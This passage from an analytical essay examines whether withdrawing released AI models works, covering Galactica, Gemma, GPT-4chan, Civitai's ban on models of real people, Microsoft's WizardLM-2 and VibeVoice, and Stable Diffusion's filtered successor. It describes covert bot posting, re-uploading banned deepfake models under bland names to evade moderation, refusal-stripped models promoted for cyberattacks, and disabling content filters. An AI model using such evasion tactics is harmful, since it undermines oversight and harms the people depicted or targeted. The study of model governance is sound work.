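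Meta could also no longer see how people used the model. The same author explained that one purpose of the demo was to learn what scientific questions people would ask a language model, so that the team could use them in further training. Google kept more oversight by leaving the API open, because API requests still pass through its servers, where it could in principle detect a fault or block an answer.

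Closing the Galactica demo made curious members of the public much less likely to see, and perhaps believe, a fabricated article about crushed glass. Removing Gemma from AI Studio likewise made its users much less likely to see a false claim about a senator. Black's main fear was that a system like Galactica "could usher in an era of deep scientific fakes", and people who set out to fake research would have a motive to download the weights. Closing the demo was at most an inconvenience to them. Blackburn's worry falls between these two cases, since an application built on Gemma may have thousands of casual users who have never heard of the model.

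### Whether Meta or Google meant to withdraw the model

Meta and Google closed the places where people without technical knowledge used Galactica and Gemma under the companies' names, but neither company tried to withdraw the model itself. Meta controlled the Galactica repository and its own Hugging Face account, and it left the files up in both. Google ended access to Gemma in AI Studio and could have ended API access just as quickly, because it runs both, but it didn't.

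One explanation is that the companies were protecting the people most at risk. A language model's false statements do more damage when readers don't expect them, and researchers and developers presumably do. Meta's model card named researchers as Galactica's main intended users, and Google described Gemma in similar terms. On this view, the mistake was showing the model to the wrong audience, so it made sense to close the demo and keep the weights public. The Galactica author's account supports this. He wrote that the team had assumed good faith, wanted people to see the model "warts and all", and "should have known better". He regretted the demo, but nothing in the passage suggests that he regretted publishing the weights.

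The timing of the closures suggests that both companies were protecting their reputations. They already knew about the fault. Meta had described it on the model card, and Google told Senator Blackburn that all language models have it. They acted only after bad publicity. Meta closed its demo after about two days of ridicule on Twitter, and Google acted within a few hours of Blackburn's letter becoming public. LeCun's "Happy?" reads as a concession to critics he thought were wrong. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, took the quick closure as close to a public admission that Meta had released Galactica too early, though Meta never conceded this.

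Both motives were probably at work, and embarrassment seems to have decided when each company acted. That matters for the self-correction argument, whose second step assumes that a developer that sees its model misbehave wants to stop it. When OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o embarrassed the company, it could end the embarrassment only by changing the model that everybody was using. Meta and Google could simply close the page where the embarrassing answers appeared and leave the model alone. Meta went on to publish the weights of its Llama models as well.

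## When a hosting site removes a model: GPT-4chan and the Civitai ban

Meta and Google closed web pages but left their model files up. In June 2022, by contrast, the hosting site Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model that imitates users of the notorious message board 4chan. The developer had not taken the files down and was asking at the time how to get them restored. Three years later, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, deleted tens of thousands of models that imitate real people. Each site could stop downloads from its own pages, but users of both had already made copies.

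### A model built from 4chan posts

Yannic Kilcher, who makes YouTube videos about AI research, fine-tuned GPT-J, a language model whose weights were freely available. He used an existing collection of posts from 2016 to 2019 on the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. Many users of that board express racist, antisemitic and misogynist views, and the new model imitated them closely. A detailed account in The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI, quotes Kilcher calling the model "the most horrible model on the internet".

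Kilcher connected the model to bots and let them post on the same board without telling its users. Over a few days the bots wrote more than 30,000 posts, about half of them within 24 hours. Users were confused until the number of posts convinced them they were dealing with a bot. He later told The Verge that it was a "prank" with little harmful effect, because people on that board expect bots and foul language.

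On 3 June 2022 he released a video about the project. He also put the trained model on Hugging Face, opened a website where anyone could talk to it, and published code for running it on a server, though not the code for the bots. In the model card, he warned that the model would very likely produce offensive text and strongly advised against using it in the real world without strict limits.

The self-correction argument assumes a developer who wants to stop misbehaviour, which does not describe Kilcher. He rejected the charge that he had designed the model to do harm, but he expected the offensive output and published the model anyway, so any correction had to come from someone else.

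### Hugging Face's steps, from the widget to the block

Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face a few weeks before the release to discuss how to handle it. The site had no gating feature yet, and its staff did not ask him to wait, though one of them later said they should have.

Complaints began the day the video came out. In *Decision to Post*, a thread on the model's Hugging Face page, KCramer asked why Kilcher had thought it a good idea to let the bots post unfiltered. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, wrote there that the model should not be open to everyone. She proposed the system medical researchers use for sensitive data, in which applicants describe their project and sign an agreement.

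Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, replied that after much internal debate the company would keep the model, provided that the model card and the video clearly warned people and the page's browser widget stayed off. He thought researchers could use the model to learn what such training data does and to study parts of the web that already end up in the training data of larger models. He also cited Kilcher's finding that GPT-4chan did better than GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The Gradient questions how much this meant, because all of these models do worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice part of the test, so a small gain may only mean that fine-tuning had made the model's answers more random.

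A commenter in KCramer's thread pointed out that switching off the widget made little difference to the people to worry about, those who would run GPT-4chan themselves. Someone typing into a browser gets one reply at a time, whereas someone with the weights can generate posts by the thousand, as Kilcher had just shown.

Hugging Face then rushed out its gating feature and switched it on for this model. Soon afterwards it disabled downloads. Kilcher opened another thread, *Conditions for availability*, to ask what he could do to get the model restored, and offered to accept warnings or registration. A staff member replied that the company had weighed open research, the spread of content that "directly hurts people", and working with the developer. Staff had first tried to agree on changes with Kilcher, but when time ran out, they judged that the harm outweighed the research value.

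In a later message the company said it would block the model "indefinitely" because it could find no licence or gating arrangement that would ensure people used the model only for research. A site that applied this standard consistently would have to block a great many models, though the company called the situation "rather unique".

Kilcher argued that nobody had shown any harm. He asked Oakden-Rayner to name a concrete harm from the model's availability that GPT-2, GPT-J or a simple list of swear words could not also have caused. The Gradient's article dismissed this as beside the point, comparing it to publishing a kit for spreading malware and saying days later that no damage had yet come to light. It also argued that Kilcher had saved would-be abusers several steps by supplying a model already tuned for hate speech and code to run it. Kilcher replied that most websites require logins,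 which would defeat his way of posting, and that he had not released the bot code.

Kilcher was right to ask what the model added to those already available, but a few days without a documented victim provide little evidence either way. GPT-J and the collection of posts were both public, so someone with the skill could make a similar model even after Hugging Face had blocked this one. That would take some effort, since Kilcher's project had lasted about three months.

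On 21 June 2022, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated a statement titled "Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan", which hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed. Hugging Face had already disabled downloads, so the signatories were condemning Kilcher's conduct more than pressing for the model's removal.

People had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times before the block. When a researcher complained in KCramer's thread that the gated files would not load, another user gave directions to a complete copy. That user later said they had made the copy because they thought the model should be allowed. Others offered copies through Twitter, Reddit, Hacker News and Kilcher's Discord server. Kilcher asked whether he could link to another source from the model's page. A staff member guessed that he could not, since that would defeat the purpose of limiting access.

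### The chance that a copy survives

Copies predictably reappeared after so many downloads. A short calculation shows why, and also when a removal might succeed.

Suppose *n* people have downloaded a model and each will independently re-upload it with chance *p*. The chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one copy reappears is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The GPT-4chan calculation uses *n* = 1,400. If one downloader in 1,000 would re-upload the file, the chance that nobody does is 0.999¹⁴⁰⁰, or about 25%, so the chance that a copy reappears is about 75%. If one in 200 would, a copy is almost certain to reappear. The other rows below show a model that a site blocked sooner, after 100 or 700 people had downloaded it.

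| People who have the file | 1 in 10,000 re-uploads | 1 in 1,000 re-uploads | 1 in 200 re-uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 700 | 7% | 50% | 97% |
| 1,400 | 13% | 75% | 99.9% |

Nobody has measured *p*, so the table shows how quickly the chance grows but does not estimate it for any real model. The table also rests on two assumptions, neither of which is quite true.

One is that each download came from a different person, which a download count cannot show. If the 1,400 downloads of GPT-4chan came from 700 people, the middle row applies.

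The other assumption is that people choose independently. But something like a credible legal threat could affect everyone at once. If there is a 50% chance that the threat deters everybody, and otherwise one person in 500 re-uploads, the average is still one in 1,000, but the chance that a copy reappears falls from 75% to about 47%. Conversely, a group that organises to save a model makes re-uploading nearly certain, however reluctant everybody else is.

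People also differ in how likely they are to re-upload a model, so survival is more likely than the formula suggests. If one of the 1,400 is certain to re-upload and the rest never would, the average probability is one in 1,400 and the formula gives a 63% chance of survival, but the true chance is 100%. GPT-4chan's case looks closer to this example. The user who posted directions to a copy was acting on principle, and the removal of a controversial model prompts such people to act.

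A hosting site has the most influence over *n*, the number of people who have the file. If Hugging Face had gated GPT-4chan from the first day, fewer people would have had the file and the site would have had some record of who they were, which might also have made them less willing to pass it on. Its staff regretted not asking for a delay. Once more than a thousand people have a file, blocking it prevents further downloads from that page but hardly changes the odds that a copy exists elsewhere.

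The calculation covers only whether a copy exists, and says nothing about how many people will find and use it.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai is a much larger test than GPT-4chan because it removed a whole category of models. Most of the models on the site are LoRAs, small add-on files that teach a general image model, such as Stable Diffusion, one style, character or person. Well before the site banned models of real people, it restricted how they could be used. Gorwa and Veale report that its 2023 rules prohibited showing real people in any "mature or suggestive" context, and that a human moderator checked new images from models that users had marked as depicting a real person. The models stayed available, and Civitai could not see what people made with them on their own computers.

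*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai up to December 2024. People had downloaded them 14,908,183 times since November 2022. Despite the tag, some of the people depicted were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In a closer study of about 2,000 models of identifiable people on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% depicted women, and none of the model cards mentioned the person's consent.

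The average Celebrity model had about 430 downloads. If one in 1,000 downloaders re-uploaded a model, each deciding independently, a model with that many downloaders would reappear about 35% of the time. The 100 most popular models averaged more than 14,000 downloads each, and at the same rate all of them would almost certainly reappear. Under these assumptions, a ban should eliminate many obscure models but few popular ones.

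Civitai announced the ban in May 2025. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, it acted because of pressure from payment processors, which did not want to be associated with non-consensual pornography. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, note that the site's announcement mainly cited regulatory compliance, not ethical concerns. Neither source reports that Civitai itself judged the models to be wrong, though it had hosted and watched them for more than two years. Civitai later deleted at least 50,000 models.

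404 Media reports that users began organising on Discord earlier that month, when Civitai first indicated that payment processors were forcing it to change its rules. The effort grew after the announcement, helped by the "short period of time" that Civitai gave the original uploaders before removing their models. Members shared software for moving models in batches and uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. They gave the files bland names such as "Test model" so that a search for a celebrity's name on Hugging Face would not find them. A separate website let users look up a model's new location by its old name.

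Those 5,000 are about a tenth of the models that Civitai deleted. Others may survive in private copies or on other sites, since 404 Media looked only on Hugging Face.

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight hosting sites for image models whose descriptions advertise a use that the major sites prohibit or restrict, and found 23,947 by the end of May 2026. This definition is broad enough to include the copying of copyrighted characters as well as sexual content and violence, and only 935 of the models depict real people. Over 40% of the models were copies that one site had mirrored from another.

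One of the eight sites is an archive that people set up to preserve models removed by Civitai and others, and it publishes no content policy. Of the 8,318 harmful models that Wang and colleagues found there, 997, or 12%, were no longer available on Civitai, where they had come from. Some removed models therefore survive, but the share is unknown because the study has no count of those that disappeared everywhere.

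Wang and colleagues also saw a burst of copying before the ban. Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025, and the next day the archive took in most of that month's harmful models. People may have been rushing to save models from the new rules, but the archive could equally have made one large import itself. The number of new harmful models on Civitai hardly changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

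Wang and colleagues traced the archive's copies on Hugging Face to 942 repositories (folders of published files) belonging to only 424 accounts. About four fifths of the repositories had no description or an empty one, which makes them hard to spot on a site that relies heavily on users to report problems. But 424 accounts are few enough for Hugging Face to review by hand.

The site can also find exact copies by their hashes, which are strings of characters computed from each file's contents. Wagner and Cetinic had a list of the deleted Civitai models with their hashes, and a 404 Media reporter used it to find the copies on Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues propose that hosting sites share such lists, so that a model removed from one can be found on the others. The method would miss derivatives, because any change to a file changes its hash.

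### Whether removal reduces use

Fewer people probably use a model after its main host removes it, but nobody seems to have counted downloads of the re-uploaded Civitai models, so the size of the drop is unknown. The Oxford figures all date from before the ban.

Civitai promoted these models as well as hosting them. Visitors could browse the Celebrity tag, and users could tip creators in the site's own currency, though tips totaled only about $1,500. Wagner and Cetinic also describe a leaderboard for creators of celebrity models. The ban ended that promotion and closed the main outlet for new models, which people were adding at almost 2,400 a month by December 2024. Anyone who wants an old one now has to know that a copy exists and where to find it. That probably stops many who would have downloaded one on impulse, and GitHub's point about obscurity applies especially to files called "Test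 model".

However, Hugging Face already hosted such models before the ban. Hawkins and colleagues found almost 200 there in December 2024, together downloaded about 78,000 times a month. Making a new one can take as little as 15 minutes on a good home computer.

Harmful models on the archive averaged about 23,000 downloads each, compared with about 1,500 for those on Civitai, but this difference does not show that removal sent people to the archive. The archive takes its descriptions from other sites, so its download figures may include downloads made there, and archivists are more likely to save popular models.

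People can also use hosted copies. Wang and colleagues found two companies that let customers run 3,930 of the harmful models over the internet, 1,517 of them from the archive's listings. These customers don't need the files or a powerful computer. Withdrawal would work here because the companies run the models themselves.

Withdrawn research datasets are an older case, and their use is better documented because researchers publish what they do. In 2014, eight cameras on Duke University's campus recorded people without their consent, and the footage became DukeMTMC, a dataset for training and testing systems that follow a person from one camera to another. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of how researchers make and use datasets, reports that DukeMTMC was taken down on 2 June 2019, after a Financial Times article. The survey judges it "nearly impossible" for researchers to keep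 control of a dataset after releasing it openly.

*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examines nearly 1,000 papers that cite three datasets of faces or people, including DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity photographs that Microsoft had also withdrawn. Their post about the research, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, reports that at least 135 papers using DukeMTMC were published after its removal, many of them at the field's leading conferences. VentureBeat's *AI datasets are prone to mismanagement, study finds* adds that derivatives containing each full dataset were still public, and that 20 code repositories offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M.

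Some of those 135 papers must have been under way when Duke's dataset disappeared, since a paper can take a year to go from experiment to publication. Researchers also needed the same test data to compare their results with earlier ones, a reason to keep using it that GPT-4chan's users didn't have. But the researchers signed their work, and editors and reviewers could have objected to it. A withdrawal should therefore have been more likely to stop them than someone who makes fake images of a classmate at home, with no signed record and no reviewer.

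There is one weak sign that use eventually fell. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) cites an earlier count of 21 GitHub projects that still used MS-Celeb-1M after its withdrawal, and found only four in December 2022. The later figure comes from a Google search that may have missed most of the projects. Newer datasets could also have drawn people away even if Microsoft had not withdrawn the old one.

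Withdrawing a flawed dataset or model makes its flaws harder to study. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit of a large collection of images and captions, argues that retraction is often "the path of least resistance" and does little about the underlying problems, while making it harder for researchers to get the data. Kilcher raised the same concern in his thread, writing that many researchers were asking him to run tests on GPT-4chan. When unofficial copies survive, an official block may hinder careful researchers more than determined abusers, who will not mind using those copies. How much this should count against removal depends on how many curious or careless people give up when the download button disappears.

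### What Hugging Face removes and what it leaves

It was open to dispute whether Hugging Face's rules allowed the models that people moved there from Civitai. Hawkins and colleagues quote a Hugging Face content policy that prohibited publishing content without "the explicit consent of the people represented", and conclude that every model of an identifiable person they found on the site probably broke it. 404 Media, writing after the ban, found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbade models of real people. It pointed out that such a model produces sexual images only if its user chooses to, and that two of the re-uploaded models were of Vladimir Putin, whom people might want to mock.

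Some uploads are much clearer violations of Hugging Face's policy, which forbids sexual content "created without explicit consent". Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, published in June 2026, found one user offering more than a dozen files explicitly made to produce nude images of politicians and other public figures. Hugging Face had removed some similar tools after press investigations in 2025, but Transformer found many others still on the site, and most of the users it had identified the year before seemed to have kept their accounts. Hugging Face did not reply to Transformer's request for comment.

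The problem extends to demos that run on Hugging Face's own servers. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, used an AI-generated picture of a woman to test the site's nine most popular image-editing demos as of 25 June 2026. According to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, seven undressed her on request, and only 3% of all the demos the group audited checked their output. Open weights don't explain this, because Hugging Face could have added a filter or closed the demos, just as it switched off GPT-4chan's widget in 2022.

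By November 2026 the same questions had arisen over cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the site's policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In July the site hosted more than 6,500 models that people had altered to remove refusals. Such a model may help with an attack, but it is not necessarily designed for one, so the ban may not cover it. The people who make these models say they are simply removing censorship.

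In early October Hugging Face removed one altered model whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use. Stokel-Walker found several others still available that their makers promoted for the same purpose. The company did not answer when he asked why it had removed that one and not the rest.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, said that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that this is a long way from offering altered models to everyone on a mass scale. His distinction supports taking altered models down even though copies would survive. It also implies that removing one prominent model while leaving similar ones up achieves very little, because people searching for it will find the others.

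A site that handles millions of files cannot give each one the attention GPT-4chan received, when the chief executive himself joined the discussion. But the October removal did not require searching millions of files. In November, the uploader of the deleted model had another altered version of the same model on the site, open to anyone who accepted its conditions. Hugging Face had decided in 2022 that such conditions were not enough for GPT-4chan.

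## When the developer deletes its own files: WizardLM-2 and VibeVoice

In the cases so far, no developer tried to withdraw its own weights. Meta and Google left theirs online, and Kilcher wanted his restored. Microsoft did try, with a language model in April 2024 and a speech model in September 2025. Both times, its own researchers had published the files, and it acted quickly to remove them.

### WizardLM-2: about 13 hours online

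WizardLM, a group of Beijing-based researchers at Microsoft, announced three language models called WizardLM-2 on Monday 15 April 2024. The largest, WizardLM-2 8x22B, was a fine-tuned version of a Mistral AI model, and the team said that people rated it close to GPT-4 in the team's own tests. Its Hugging Face post linked to the weights of this model and of the smallest, WizardLM-2 7B, both under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The team promised the middle model, with 70 billion weights, and a demo in the following days.

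The files were gone by the next day. When a user asked about them, the team replied that it had not released a model for months, did not know the new release process well and had "accidentally missed" a required step, toxicity testing. It said it was finishing the test quickly and would re-release the model as soon as possible.

The ID of a post on X encodes the time it was posted. Based on these IDs, the announcement went out at 15:47 UTC on 15 April and the apology, which FavTutor reproduces, at 05:10 UTC on 16 April, so the weights were probably public for about 13 hours at most.

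Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024), summarising a report by The Information, states that the team had broken a Microsoft rule requiring the company's Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication. The board tests whether a model can do harmful things, such as produce violent or disturbing content. Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 because nobody had checked it, not because of any output a user had received.

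The removal also took away models unrelated to the missed test. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wrote on 16 April that all of the team's models and datasets on the site had become private. People had been downloading the models more than 100,000 times a month, and he warned that some demos would stop working. He apologised to users and said he was trying to reach the team and Microsoft to find a solution.

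### The copies, and a hosting company's toxicity test

Several people had already downloaded WizardLM-2 and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. Microsoft declined to comment to 404 Media. Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024) adds that WizardLM's Discord channel seemed to contain a link to a list of copies.

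At least one re-upload was on Hugging Face by 16 April, the day of the apology. That day, as Microsoft's own pages about the model were disappearing, the user xzuyn changed the links in the re-upload's description to point to archived pages (*Replace links with ones from Wayback Machine*).

Companies that rent out access to open-weight models had also been quick. One of them, OctoAI, added WizardLM-2 8x22B to its service at about the time Microsoft withdrew it, and kept it there. OctoAI listed the model as experimental under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" because it planned to replace it with better variants as they appeared. A customer who had read about the withdrawal might not have recognised the model under that name.

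OctoAI then did the kind of test that the WizardLM team had missed. Its partner Vijil, a company that evaluates AI systems, sent the model 9,900 provocative prompts in nine categories, such as insults, threats and sexually explicit material, and a second model judged whether each answer was toxic. WizardLM-2 scored 98.33 out of 100, where higher is better, compared with 89.46 for the Mistral model it was made from. OctoAI also reported a score of 92.93 for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, a popular smaller model.

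That last total looks like a mistake. The other two are plain averages of the nine category scores, and the same calculation for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct gives 98.49. WizardLM-2 was therefore about as clean as an ordinary chat model of the time and much cleaner than the model it came from.

The result is reassuring but limited. OctoAI was selling access to the model it was testing. Only 50 of the prompts were adversarial attacks, which try to trick a model into misbehaving, and WizardLM-2 failed two of them while the other models failed none. The test also measured offensive language, so it could miss a polite explanation of how to hurt someone. The board at Microsoft was apparently interested in harmful tasks more broadly.

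### The re-release that did not come

Microsoft seems never to have re-released WizardLM-2. In July 2024 the team was still promoting the method behind it in a new paper. Wiggers (2025) reported in *Tencent hires WizardLM team, a Microsoft AI group with an odd history* that the researchers had left for Tencent. He described the withdrawal and the re-uploads but mentioned no official re-release. In June 2026 the WizardLM account on Hugging Face had no public models.

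The 70-billion-weight version also never appeared on that account. It was the only part of the family the team could still withhold, because they had not yet published its files.

People can still pay to use the largest version. In October 2026, OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosting companies, listed it for $0.62 per million tokens and still described it as Microsoft's most advanced Wizard model (*WizardLM-2 8x22B*, 2024). HammerAI, which offers free chats with AI characters, sends it the most traffic, and a tool for writing novels is fourth. The top five apps account for about 1.1 billion tokens, or roughly $700 at the listed price. OpenRouter does not state the period these counts cover, but unless it is very short, selling access to the model is a small business.

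Only one company still runs the model for OpenRouter. If it stopped, OpenRouter's customers would lose access at once, much as NTIA expected of large models that few people can run at home. Microsoft's withdrawal has not caused this in two and a half years, but the host may eventually drop the model for lack of customers.

### VibeVoice: about ten days online

VibeVoice turns a written script into speech. According to the *VibeVoice Technical Report*, it can produce up to 90 minutes of conversation among as many as four speakers. If a user supplies a recording of someone's voice, the model will read the script in a similar voice. The Decoder reported that listeners preferred VibeVoice's output to that of commercial systems from Google and ElevenLabs.

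Microsoft published VibeVoice on 25 August 2025 with 1.5 billion weights, under the permissive MIT licence. A larger version with about 7 billion followed the next day. In the launch notes, which Ecosyste.ms preserves, Microsoft called this version a preview, said it was on a researcher's personal Hugging Face account, and listed moving it to the official account as a remaining task.

Microsoft had anticipated misuse of VibeVoice. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Unveils VibeVoice for Longer Conversational AI Audio* describes an audible notice that the speech was AI-generated, a hidden watermark, and a ban on impersonation, disinformation and live deepfakes. Microsoft still removed the code and the larger model within about ten days.

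According to its own log, a VibeVoice community group made a backup on 4 September, after the files had disappeared. Microsoft's explanation is dated 5 September, so the backup was online before most people knew why the files had gone. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, someone asked why the code and the large model had been removed, and noted in the same comment that MIT-licensed copies were "floating around".

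### How Microsoft's notice changed

Microsoft wrote that after the release it had "discovered instances where the tool was used in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but it did not describe them. Impersonation is the obvious guess, since the project page warned of fake audio being used for fraud and disinformation, but Microsoft has not confirmed it.

In a December 2025 copy of Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) page, the company wrote that it had disabled the repository "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". By May 2026, Microsoft had changed the entry, still dated 5 September 2025, to say that it had removed the code for the speech-generating model.

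The first wording set a condition that Microsoft could not meet, because other people already had the weights and the code. Taken literally, it would have kept the page disabled permanently, but Microsoft had begun publishing new models there before it changed the sentence. In the second wording, Microsoft claims only that it has stopped offering one piece of software, which is more accurate.

Microsoft was still offering the small, 1.5-billion-parameter version of VibeVoice on its Hugging Face account in August 2026. The file history of Microsoft's *VibeVoice-1.5B* shows no changes to the weights since the first upload. The community's log records that Microsoft removed the "models", in the plural, so the small one may have been offline briefly. If so, the same files came back. Microsoft's project page still linked to them in May 2026, next to a demo marked "Disabled".

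The VibeVoice community says the small model can also clone a voice from a recording, though it recommends the larger one as more stable. Microsoft may have left the small model up because it thought the output was less convincing, or because it expected that few people could run the weights without the code. But the backup included the code, so anyone could combine it with the weights from Microsoft's own account.

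### The limits on later versions

Microsoft continued the VibeVoice project and on 3 December 2025 published VibeVoice-Realtime-0.5B, a smaller model that begins speaking about 300 milliseconds after it receives text. It speaks in one voice at a time, which users choose from a set Microsoft has prepared. Anyone who wants a different voice has to ask the team.

The restriction is part of the download. To imitate someone, the software must first turn a recording into the numerical form that the model uses as a voice. Microsoft says on the model's information page, *VibeVoice Realtime 0.5B*, that it left out the component that does this so that users could not create their own voices. The VibeVoice community added the new model to its package a day after the release and told users that voice cloning did not work with it. Someone with enough skill might restore the function, but they would have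 to build a replacement for the missing component, whereas with the August model they only had to supply a recording.

Most of the other safeguards, including the audible notice and the watermark, had already come with the August release and had not prevented the uses that led Microsoft to withdraw it. The new page lists forbidden uses in more detail, including cloning a real person's voice for satire, advertising or ransom without recorded consent. It advises users who need several speakers to use the other VibeVoice models, which are the ones that can clone voices.

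In January 2026 Microsoft added VibeVoice-ASR, which turns speech into text and so raises little concern about impersonation. By then outsiders had developed the withdrawn models further than Microsoft had. Microsoft had promised example training code in its launch notes, and after the removal the VibeVoice community wrote its own, telling users that they could adapt the model "to a new language or a new voice". In August 2026 Hugging Face listed 85 models that cite the technical report, including Microsoft's own. This count does not measure how many people use them.

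### The two withdrawals side by side

| | WizardLM-2 | VibeVoice |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | 15 April 2024 | 25 August 2025; larger version 26 August |
| Time online before removal | About 13 hours | About 10 days |
| Reason for removal | The team had missed a required toxicity test | People had used the model in ways Microsoft did not intend |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | MIT |
| First known re-upload | By 16 April, the day of the apology | 4 September, the day before Microsoft's explanation |
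| What Microsoft took down | Everything, including the team's older models | The code and the larger model |
| Official files in 2026 | None on the team's account | The 1.5-billion version, unchanged, and later models that cannot clone voices |
| Other access in 2026 | Paid access through OpenRouter | The community's copies of the code and both models |

VibeVoice was online nearly twenty times as long as WizardLM-2, but copies of both reappeared about equally fast. People seem to have posted copies of VibeVoice as a precaution after it vanished from its official page, using files they already had. The longer period online mainly meant that more people had the files.

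### What speed and goodwill could do

Thirteen hours is quick for a large company, especially since the WizardLM team had announced its models shortly before midnight in Beijing, but it was still too slow. Nobody has published a download count for WizardLM-2, but the team's older models together drew over 100,000 downloads a month, or about 1,800 in 13 hours. If the new models were downloaded at even half that rate, enough people had the files to make a surviving copy likely, by the same arithmetic as in the discussion of GPT-4chan. The team also spent those hours advertising the release, and publicity brings in downloads fastest at the start.

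To do much better, Microsoft would have had to delete the files within minutes, before anyone had finished downloading them. It could have done so only if it already knew about the fault when it published them. With WizardLM-2 it could have known, because a company can check for a missing approval before release. It could not have learned within minutes that people were misusing VibeVoice, because they had to use it first.

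Goodwill mattered more than speed, though it worked partly against Microsoft. Few of the people who made copies seem to have been hostile to the company. The VibeVoice community says its backup is meant to preserve the code and keep it accessible, and its log includes Microsoft's statement about responsible use. The licences allowed this copying. Hugging Face's chief executive apologised for the removal of the WizardLM models, and re-uploads gave users whose software had just broken a way to get it working again.

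Microsoft had described an administrative slip. But OctoAI noticed that because the company mentioned toxicity testing, users on Reddit assumed that WizardLM-2 was toxic and clamoured for it.

Microsoft could have helped most by keeping its promise to test WizardLM-2 and release it again. OctoAI's results suggest that the model would probably have passed a basic toxicity test. An official, tested version would have given cautious users a reason to leave the unofficial copies. If the test had found a fault, Microsoft could have disclosed it and warned the hosting companies. Instead, people who wanted WizardLM-2 had only the unofficial copies, and Microsoft didn't tell them whether those were safe.

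Re-releasing the same model would not have helped with VibeVoice, because the problem was its ability to imitate voices convincingly. The people Microsoft most wanted to stop were already misusing the model, so they already had the files. Removing the code may have discouraged newcomers who would have tried imitating a colleague's voice for fun. In spring 2026, a Hacker News commenter who knew the withdrawn larger version complained that it was slow, needed a lot of memory and had been trained on noisy recordings, and said they used other speech models instead. Those drawbacks would not deter a fraudster who needs only one convincing phone message.

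People who rely on open-weight models may also be learning to copy them early. According to an unconfirmed item in Daily News, *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*, Microsoft took down a family of image models in July 2026. Users reportedly shared copies and advised one another to back up the code, which was still on GitHub. If that habit spreads, more people will already have copies when a developer deletes its files, even if the developer acts faster than Microsoft did in 2024.

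## Whether people stop using superseded image models

WizardLM-2 and VibeVoice stayed in circulation after Microsoft deleted its copies, but a model can still disappear if people lose interest in it. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute suggested that a developer can speed this up by publishing a safer replacement. The Stable Diffusion image models come close to a test of that idea. About five weeks after version 1.5 came out, Stability AI published a successor that it had deliberately made worse at producing sexual images, and many users did not want it. The official download pages for both versions are now gone, but people still use both.

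### Version 1.5 and the argument over who could publish it

Stable Diffusion makes a picture from a written description. The first version came out in August 2022 from a research group at LMU Munich, working with Runway, an AI video software company, and the London start-up Stability AI. By November, other people had built hundreds of models and tools on it, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*.

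Runway published version 1.5 on its own Hugging Face account in October 2022. In *Legal issue(s)*, a thread on the model's page, the Hugging Face employee julien-c wrote that Stability AI had requested a takedown, calling the model a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face flagged the page while it waited for a formal legal request, and asked both companies to explain publicly. Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach. He wrote that Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU had developed the model, and that Stability AI had donated the computing power to retrain it. Stability AI then dropped its request.

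A takedown would probably have achieved little by then, since one commenter joked about copying the whole repository while reading the argument. But the dispute shows a weakness in the self-correction argument, which assumes that a model has one developer. Three organisations contributed to Stable Diffusion, and they disagreed about whether version 1.5 should be public.

Several commenters suspected that Stability AI had been holding back version 1.5 until it could limit explicit images and fake pictures of celebrities. One thought this was pointless because version 1.4 was already public and people had quickly worked out how to switch off its content filter. The commenter wrote that restricting later versions "will only result in fewer people deciding to upgrade".

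### The filtered successor

Stable Diffusion 2 came out in late November 2022. Stability AI had removed most sexual images from its training data, and the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, explained why on Discord, according to The Decoder: "You can't have children and NSFW [sexual] content in an open model." A model that has learned to draw both can combine them, and anyone running it can turn off a separate filter.

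The filter used a classifier that scored each image from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be unsafe. Stability AI trained the model only on images that scored below a threshold, which it first set at 0.1. This was very strict, since it excluded any image rated at least 10% likely to be unsafe. Presumably it also excluded many harmless pictures of people.

Two weeks later Stability AI relaxed the filter in version 2.1, which it announced in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022). According to *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, a page in Microsoft's model catalogue, the company started from version 2 and trained it for 55,000 more steps at the old threshold, then for 155,000 at a threshold of 0.98, which excludes only images that the classifier is almost certain about.

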